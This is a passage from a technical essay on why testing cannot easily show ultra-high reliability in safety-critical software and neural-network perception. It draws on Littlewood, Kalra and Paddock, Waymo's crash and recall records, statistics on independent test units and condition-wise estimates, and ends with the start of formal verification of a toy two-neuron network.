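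Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But flight control software receives inputs too quickly for this to help, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Protection systems, which act only rarely, are much easier to test. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers tested the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station on about 46,000 demands, enough for 99 per cent confidence in a rate of at most one failure per 10,000 demands.

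#### Counting repaired faults

Most test programmes find failures, and engineers repair the faults behind them. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the times between these failures and extend it to predict how reliable the software will be after the latest repair.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded how often a program failed as its bugs were removed. The failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one removal to 0.0008 after six. To meet the objective for 10-hour flights at ten inputs a second, it would have to fall to about 3 in 10¹⁵. According to the fitted curve, that would take 23 removals, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve still holds eleven powers of ten below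 the last measured value.

The reason, according to Littlewood, is that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so those that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

He also has a more basic objection, which applies at any level of reliability. A repair may introduce a new fault, and the history before the repair contains no information about it. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free trials since the last change. This is especially apt for a learned component. Retraining a network on more pictures of faded signs adjusts all of its weights, so it may stop the network from missing those signs but cause other misses that no earlier test could have found.

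#### Adding independent versions

Engineers make hardware reliable by duplicating parts. The obvious equivalent for software is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the system follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, and testers would only have to measure a failure rate of one in a million for each version.

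The whole gain comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100. To test the assumption, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input. The system fails whenever this happens, so the probability of a joint failure must be below the system's objective, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

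Evidence from less reliable programs indicates that separately written versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together so often that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood describes, is that some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail together even if their teams have nothing in common. Suppose 2 per cent of images are hard, and each of two detectors misses the pedestrian in half of those and in no others. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1 per cent. If their misses are independent within the hard images, both miss the same pedestrian once in 200 images, whereas independence across all images would imply once in 10,000. The same applies to two networks that both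 perform poorly in fog, even if different teams trained them.

Butler and Finelli also consider a general model of joint failures but reject it, because validating the model would take more testing than validating a single system. The remaining options are to lower the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate or to give up on measurement. For a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, their argument still holds for evidence gathered by watching a system from outside, but it does not show that such reliability is unattainable. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out the claims made for them in advance, though equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

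### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use Bayesian reasoning to work out what an observer should expect of a system after a failure-free test. The observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them based on the test result.

Take an observer who knows nothing at the start and considers every failure rate λ equally likely. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After a clean run of t₀ hours, the observer therefore gives each rate that much weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the weighted rates gives

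$$R(t)=\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. As far as this observer can tell, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

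This agrees with the rule of three. With the same prior beliefs, the probability that the rate is below 3/t₀ after a failure-free run is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini say that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer's prior beliefs are extremely strong.

A good development process is unlikely to have a long enough track record to justify such beliefs. If a company's method has produced ten systems and all ten met their objective, someone with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance that the next system succeeds at 11 in 12, by the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 1 in 12 chance of missing the objective is far too high for a critical system, and few methods have even that much evidence behind them.

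In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their original paper still valid two decades later. They acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The results of such tests, however, are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output is right. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle overlooks a whole class of errors, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence much above 99 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit to what tests can show, although other writers often credit them with figures such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers have the resources to gather.

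### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before the final test, but they can seldom justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao and others, requires only a partial statement of belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention an early form that combines test results with evidence that the software contains no faults. Nobody can claim that a perception network is free of faults, but the method can also use a weaker claim.

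Suppose the target is a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and engineers can justify being 90 per cent sure that the true value is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement, and the method uses the one that makes a failure-free test least reassuring. It places the whole 90 per cent at 1 in 100,000, the top of the range the engineers are confident in, and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable component is most likely to pass the test.

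The component now gets through 1,000 trials. A good one would do so with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.37, so the engineers' confidence that the objective is met becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.99}{0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.37}\approx 0.96$$

Any other beliefs consistent with the statement would give at least this much confidence. About 750 trials are enough to reach 95 per cent confidence, a quarter of the number the rule of three requires.

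The saving depends heavily on how sure the engineers were before testing. If they were only 50 per cent sure, they would need about 3,000 trials, so using the rule of three in this example is equivalent to starting from even odds. If they were only 10 per cent sure, like the company with ten good networks among its 100 candidates, they would need about 5,200.

For aircraft systems, the method helps much less than it may seem to. If the objective is one failure per billion hours and engineers are 90 per cent sure that the true rate is ten times lower, they still need about 830 million failure-free hours. If they are 94 per cent sure, they need some 210 million, and at 95 per cent they need none, because they already believe what the test was supposed to establish. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in 1993. After testing a system for a thousand hours, an observer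 can claim even odds that it will survive a million hours only if they more or less believed the claim at the outset.

Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful when the objective is moderate, as for Pai's detector, and the prior evidence differs in kind from the test. For a network, that evidence might include a formal proof covering small regions of the input space, which engineers can combine with sampling. They must not count the same evidence twice. If the 90 per cent came from earlier runs on the same recordings, another failure-free run on them adds little.

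### Counting miles

Road vehicles have an easier target than aircraft because people compare them with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours.

Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance comes from the zero-failure bound, which divides three by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries, and the same fleet could cover that in two months.

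Kalra and Paddock stress that these are minimum distances, since real cars will have failures. If the cars' true death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, a test with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. If the cars are only 5 per cent better, it needs 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it would change again during a test that took decades.

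"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 Waymo gives for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 Waymo gives for human drivers.

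The comparison with human drivers depends on the estimated human crash rate. Waymo calculates this rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. It includes its own crashes regardless of fault.

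The most disputable adjustment is for crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but the US road safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and its cars had 82 per cent fewer airbag-deployment crashes. Under-reporting therefore cannot account for most of the gap.

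An outside check had a similar result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles with some 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places, counting only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

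The results vary by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis found 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistency about which crashes are reportable may explain the lower one. In Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers. But Collision Repair Mag notes that IIHS had only about 555,000 miles of data there. Human drivers, at their average rate across the four cities, would have about two crashes in that distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have reversed the result.

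Critics do not generally deny that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Streetsblog objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo adds that its cities have no appreciable snow, and that it cannot yet adjust for time of day.

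Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists further threats. Companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, and an average can hide situations in which the cars behave negligently or shift risk on to other people. The second problem would remain even if the averages were compared perfectly. A car that is much safer than a human driver overall could still be more dangerous in, say, road works at night, and people there would bear the extra risk.

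### Deaths and new software versions

Waymo's record is long enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers on the streets where it operates. The gap between its 180 crashes and the human baseline of 1,000 is far too large to be due to chance, and no plausible error in the baseline would close it. Even the three serious crashes support a firm conclusion, because they are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of at most 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

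The evidence on deaths is weaker, partly because Waymo's most severe category combines them with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in any of these crashes, the rule of three would only place the rate below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used. With one death, the upper limit would be about 1.7. The national figure is also a doubtful standard for city taxis, because it covers motorcycles, lorries and rural roads. A fleet with a fifth of the national death rate would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate is below that figure.

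If the same proportion of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, deaths should have fallen by about as much as serious injuries. This assumption is reasonable, but it has not been tested over the miles driven. The fatal crashes that remain may come from rare situations that human drivers handle without difficulty.

All 271.3 million miles were driven by cars already in service, running many versions of the software. Koopman argues that every update may invalidate previous experience, and suggests that updates may come weekly. Littlewood's rule for repaired programs would restart the count each time. The size of the fleet reduces this problem for common events. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it was adding more than half a million a day. If a new version is as good as the record so far, about three days of driving should normally show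 that its injury rate is below the human rate.

Discovering that an update has made the cars worse takes much longer. If the injury rate rose by half, from 0.67 to 1.0 per million miles, it would still be far below the human rate, and engineers would need over 40 million miles, or about two and a half months, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. For deaths, the cars would take 16 months to drive the 275 million miles that the zero-failure bound requires, and the company would probably have replaced the version several times by then.

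Passengers and other road users are already exposed to the risk during all of these miles, so the miles cannot justify releasing a version. Waymo says it decides whether each release candidate is safe enough through its safety framework and safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Engineers could use the miles driven by earlier versions as prior evidence for the next one, as in conservative Bayesian inference, if they could measure how similar the versions are. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed, and such a measure is harder to find for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed.

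## Why test data may not represent operation

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the component will operate. Traffic recordings seldom satisfy either assumption. One drive produces thousands of very similar images, and a test fleet that goes out mostly on dry days collects few images of rain.

### Counting independent units

An independent unit is a piece of test data that counts as one separate draw. For Pai's detector, each sign is one unit, however many images show it. Likewise, 40 images of one lorry, saved over 20 seconds, are closer to one trial than to 40. After 3,000 such images without a failure, engineers who count each image would claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. But the images come from 75 recordings, which only support a claim of below 1 in 25.

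Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this choice matters. Their detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car it finds in a frame, the cloud of points returned by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. For each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained four networks of the same design from different random starting weights and merged their boxes. A detection is uncertain if the four networks place the box differently or have little confidence in it. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the path-planning software.

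The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. A statistical procedure picks a threshold that keeps this share within the limit, with 95 per cent confidence, as long as future data resemble the data used to pick it. Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold picked in one condition still kept the share within the limit in another. They moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, each with its own separately trained detector. Each test could show that the system met the limit in the new condition, show that it exceeded the limit, or be inconclusive.

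These 240 tests covered several limits and random divisions of the data. When each frame was treated as an independent unit, 168 tests gave a definite answer, but only 5 did when the unit was a recorded sequence (a nuScenes scene of about 20 seconds or a KITTI drive). All 5 showed that the system met a limit of 10 per cent on nuScenes, a loose limit that Patel and Jung included for exploration and not as a target.

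The zero-failure bound explains the drop. For a limit of 1 per cent, engineers need at least 299 independent units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The second number is higher because the test is two-sided and splits its 5 per cent error probability between the two directions. Both numbers assume that the system accepts no wrong detections, and each condition needs its own units. The nuScenes test data included 414 frames in rain, more than the 368 needed, but only 9 to 12 of its 67 scenes were in rain. Twelve rain scenes without an error could show only that the share of wrong detections is below about 26 per cent. All 67 scenes without an error could lower that bound to about 5 per cent.

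Daytime rain made up 24 of the 150 nuScenes scenes that Patel and Jung used. At that rate, a team would have to record about 4,200 scenes, or about 23 hours of driving, to get 667 in rain. That much driving is feasible, but the scenes would not be fully independent, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous recording with the same car, day and weather. The team would need several hundred different rainy drives, which it can collect faster by going out whenever it rains.

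Counting only whole sequences may be too strict, since the 40th frame of a scene usually adds some information to the first. Roughly, n frames in groups of m are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same group. If ρ were 0.1, the 67 test scenes would be equivalent to about 550 independent frames, enough for a 1 per cent limit. If ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 210, which is too few. Patel and Jung plan to estimate this dependence. They argue that the unit has to be the sequence until somebody has done so for the data in question.

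If engineers divide frames at random, near-identical neighbours end up in both the data for choosing a threshold and the data for testing it. Patel and Jung therefore repeated their frame-based analysis with each whole sequence in one set or the other, while still counting frames. Every limit that consistently failed after a change of condition in the first analysis also did so in the second. The direction of these findings is therefore credible, but their stated error probability is not.

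A threshold can also meet any limit by rejecting nearly every detection, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. At the 1 per cent limit, the transferred thresholds that passed the frame-based test let through at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. The planner would not receive the other cars, and missing them may be more dangerous than receiving a few that do not exist. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for missed objects, which needs its own independent units.

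### How an average hides a dangerous condition

Even a large set of independent units can mislead if the conditions in it do not match those on the road. Engineers can split the overall failure probability p into a sum over conditions:

$$p = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c$$

Here π<sub>c</sub> is the share of cases that occur in condition c, and p<sub>c</sub> is the component's failure probability in that condition. The table applies this to a made-up pedestrian detector with a target of at most 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000.

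| Condition | Encounters per 100,000 | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 75,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15 |
| Dry, night | 17,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Rain, daylight | 7,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Rain, night | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| All conditions | 100,000 | 1 in 1,124 | 89 |

The detector meets its objective with 11 misses to spare, but at night in the rain it misses one pedestrian in 20. Rainy nights account for 1 per cent of the encounters and more than half of all the misses. A test on 3,000 encounters in natural proportions would include about 30 from rainy nights, and there is a one in five chance that the detector would detect the pedestrians in all of them. To show that the miss rate on rainy nights is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need 3,000 rainy-night encounters, which means 300,000 encounters in natural proportions.

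Setting an objective for each condition protects against a mix of conditions in operation that differs from the mix in the recordings. Patel and Jung point out that a component that stays within its limit in every condition also stays within it on average, whatever the mix. Their proof requires that the conditions do not overlap and that each one looks the same in operation as in the recordings.

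Engineers who also want the average need the shares π<sub>c</sub> to reweight their test results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that scores 94 per cent on one tester's mix of cat and dog pictures, 86 per cent on another's and 90.7 per cent on the mix found in Germany.

Conditions on a railway or a road depend on one another, so testers cannot find how often a combination occurs by multiplying the frequencies of its parts. Snow is rare in summer, for example, and sharp curves are rare on high-speed lines. Writing down a probability for every combination would take too long and be hard to keep up to date. In Wiesbrock's method, experts provide only the frequency of each property on its own and a function that describes how one property affects another. An algorithm then works out the combinations, and testers draw test cases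 from them at random. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough frequencies gave better results than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations without regard to how common they are.

### A standard score that did not fall in rain

Engineers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

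When Patel and Jung applied a threshold set in clear weather to detections made in rain, the AUROC of one uncertainty measure improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. But the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 0.09 to 0.17, well above the 10 per cent limit.

The AUROC does not depend on the proportion of detections that are wrong, so it did not fall. Before any rejection, about 33 per cent of detections were wrong in clear weather and about 42 per cent in rain. If the threshold accepts 18 per cent of the wrong detections and 65 per cent of the correct ones in both kinds of weather, then out of 100 detections in clear weather it accepts 6 wrong and 44 correct, so 12 per cent of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain it accepts 7.6 wrong and 37.7 correct, so 17 per cent are wrong. Patel and Jung measured the same rise, from 0.12 to 0.17, when they pooled the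 detections from all frames. Their average over frames rose further because the wrong detections were spread differently in rain, and a frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100 per cent wrong.

The rain result is only an estimate. It comes from 24 rain scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, and it assumes that frames are independent. The nuScenes detector was also weak, matching only 40 per cent of the annotated cars, so another detector would have different figures. With any detector, though, if wrong detections become more common, a threshold that separates them from correct ones as well as before will still let more of them through.

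On KITTI, the AUROC fell from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones, while the share of wrong detections rose from 34 to 76 per cent. An engineer who monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem with distance but not the one with rain.

### Estimating each situation separately

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps the conditions apart from the start. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and count the component's successes and failures in each. The data can come from test sets or from a component that runs in the car without controlling it. In each situation, CUBICS starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a few observations cannot produce an extreme estimate:

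$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{trials}+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{\text{trials}+2}$$

The method then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs and combines them into an overall figure that includes the uncertainty from situations with little data.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a camera-based detector, using 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public set of driving recordings. The counts for people were as follows.

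| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall looks very certain, but a reader could not infer the fog result from it. Only 22 people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so finding all of them would have raised the pooled recall from 0.653 to just 0.654. With so few cases, the true recall in that situation could be between about 10 and 44 per cent. The range should probably be wider, because CUBICS treats each person as a separate trial, although people in the same foggy image share the same fog. An engineer could collect more foggy recordings or remove fog at dawn and dusk from the ODD.

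The combined estimate for people must equal the pooled estimate of 0.653, because the weights came from the same images. CUBICS improves on the pooled estimate only when engineers supply frequencies from actual operation. Here it adds a breakdown by situation and an uncertainty about 21 times larger than the pooled one.

The data contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS still estimates the detector's recall there at one third, almost entirely because of the imaginary success. Herd and colleagues consider this graceful because CUBICS also reports a high uncertainty, 0.67, but anyone who copied only the estimate into a safety case would be crediting the detector with a success it never had. If the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. Wrong labels do more harm. For example, when Herd and colleagues deliberately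 assigned clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose towards the one for clear days.

The number of situations is the main practical limit on testing. The stop-sign detector in the York example had to work in 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage to the sign. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 299 independent units for each combination, or about 517,000 in total. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy, which reduces the total but assumes the component performs similarly within each group.

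### Deriving the conditions from data

All of these calculations start from a list of conditions, which experts usually write early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, think such lists are often incomplete. Experts can state the range of a single quantity, such as altitude, but find it much harder to predict which combinations of altitude, speed and weather will occur.

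Their method builds the ODD from recordings. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new state x then gets a combined score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If a state scores 0.6 for one anchor point, 0.5 for another and almost nothing for the rest, its total is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. States whose total is above a threshold belong to the ODD. Engineers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them. If they also have examples that should lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until those examples fall below the threshold.

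This makes gaps in the recordings visible, since a state far from every anchor point has a score near zero. It does not supply the shares π<sub>c</sub>, because the method merges near-identical records, so a state visited a thousand times influences the shape no more than one visited once. A high score means only that similar states occurred, not that the component works in that state. The region also covers only the recorded quantities. If no one logs traffic cones, a lane closure will not be marked as unusual, however much data is collected.

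Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from hazards instead. For a self-parking car, they draw a fault tree for a collision with a pedestrian to identify contributing conditions, such as rain, fog, poor lighting, a wet surface and speed. They then run simulations and fit a decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from data, to find the values at which the car stops being safe.

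The published rules need checking. At certain levels of light and visibility, one rule places all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if rain stays below 1.84 centimetres an hour. Under these rules, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is both inside and outside the ODD. A reviewer can see this contradiction because the rules are short and plainly worded. Readable runtime monitors that learn similar rules from a component's errors can also reveal unsuspected conditions.

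### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's crash record of 271 million miles obscures one such condition, freeway driving. The company began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its engineers knew that freeways differ from city streets. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported an engineering director as saying that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can also be different.

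Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA in 2026, describes 13 cases in which the company's cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car did so on 11 April and five on 19 April, past signs that the ramps were closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone in some circumstances, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Testing the perception component alone could have found only the first fault.

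Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume the rides on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, and three more cases followed on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the department called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. In a second recall, on 19 November, the company said it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars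 over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo says that none of the 11 cases in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so they did not add to its injury-crash rate. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) noted that the cars' crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using a human crash rate from roads other than freeways. The whole fleet drives half a million miles a day, so the 11 cases amount to about one per two million miles, which is slightly rarer than Waymo's injury crashes. The relevant figure for a road worker behind the cones is the share of closures that the cars enter. In its report on the first recall, Waymo counted the entries but not the closures that its cars passed correctly, so that share is unknown.

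The cases also came in clusters. All 13 cases in the spring fell on three dates, and on 5 November three cars entered the same closure on Route 101. The company nevertheless called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. The independent unit is therefore the closure, not the car, so a hundred cars that pass one well-marked closure correctly are much closer to one success than to a hundred.

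### What an update does to earlier evidence

The autumn cases came after a software update that Waymo had made to prevent them. An update can also introduce a fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the start of the defect to a software release on 20 August 2025 and its end to another on 5 November. Miles driven before the August release could not have revealed the defect. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA is investigating whether the November release failed to fix it, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

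Littlewood's rule for repaired programs would discard all earlier evidence at each retraining. Engineers can sometimes keep part of it by comparing the old network with the new one. If the new network fails on some input, then either the old one failed there too or the two gave different outputs. Hence

$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{outputs differ})$$

Comparing the outputs of the old and retrained networks requires no labels, so engineers can use any independent recordings from the conditions of use. Suppose they have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the old network fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the two networks then agree on another 3,000 independent cases, engineers can be about 90 per cent confident that the new one fails less than twice in 1,000. A retrained network will differ more often than that, because retraining is meant to change its behaviour.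 People then have to label the cases where the outputs differ to see which network was right.

The comparison should also be made condition by condition. Suppose developers retrain the detector in the table above on more rainy-night images. Its total misses per 100,000 encounters fall from 89 to 66, an improvement of about a quarter. Misses on rainy nights fall from 50 to 10, but misses on dry nights rise from 17 to 34. The detector is now twice as likely to miss a pedestrian on a dry night, which a test of the average miss rate alone would not show.

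Engineers can run a new version on the old test recordings, but the results become weaker evidence with repeated use. Even with a fresh test of 3,000 trials for each version, if a company retrains 20 networks that each fail once in 1,000 cases, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes without a failure. When the recordings are reused, developers also learn which cases the last version failed and may add similar ones to the training data. A clean result then shows mainly that they fixed those cases.

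Records from service can also be unrepresentative if they come from an older version of the component. CUBICS gives all past observations equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that old ones can make its estimates overconfident. If the old version of a person detector found 900 of 1,000 people in some situation and the new version finds 50 of its first 100, the combined estimate is still 86 per cent. Keeping a separate count for each version would show the drop immediately, but each count would start with few observations.

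Thresholds also do not transfer safely between networks. When Patel and Jung applied an uncertainty threshold from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector, it accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections instead of 8 per cent. The KITTI detector was better at telling wrong detections from correct ones, but its uncertainty values were lower overall, so the threshold was too lenient. Two versions of one network would usually differ less than these detectors, which had different sensors, locations and training. A team that retrains a network still has to choose its thresholds again and test them on new independent units in each condition.

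## What formal proof can establish about a neural network

Testers would need about half a million independent recordings to show that the stop-sign detector in the York example has a failure rate below 1 per cent in every combination of its conditions. Each recording would test the network on only one input, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a region and holds however often those inputs occur.

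The claims that can be proved have a fixed form. An engineer states a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to establish that

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ in } X,\quad f(x) \text{ is in } Y$$

Here f is the trained network with its weights fixed. X and Y correspond to the conditions ψ and φ in a conventional specification. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

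### A network with two neurons

Take a made-up network that slows a car gently behind other traffic. Its input x is the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its output y is the braking force as a share of the maximum, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. The network has two neurons, a and b:

$$a=\max(0,\,x),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x-0.5),\qquad y=a-b$$

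Each neuron computes a sum, then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common function that replaces negative values with zero. A graph is enough to answer the question here, because y rises with x from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there. A verifier cannot rely on a graph for real networks, which can have thousands of inputs.

The simplest method computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. This is above 0.6, so the method cannot prove that the network is safe, although it is. The bound is loose because it combines the largest a, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest b, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less. In a deep network, these overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, so the ranges can soon become too wide to be useful.

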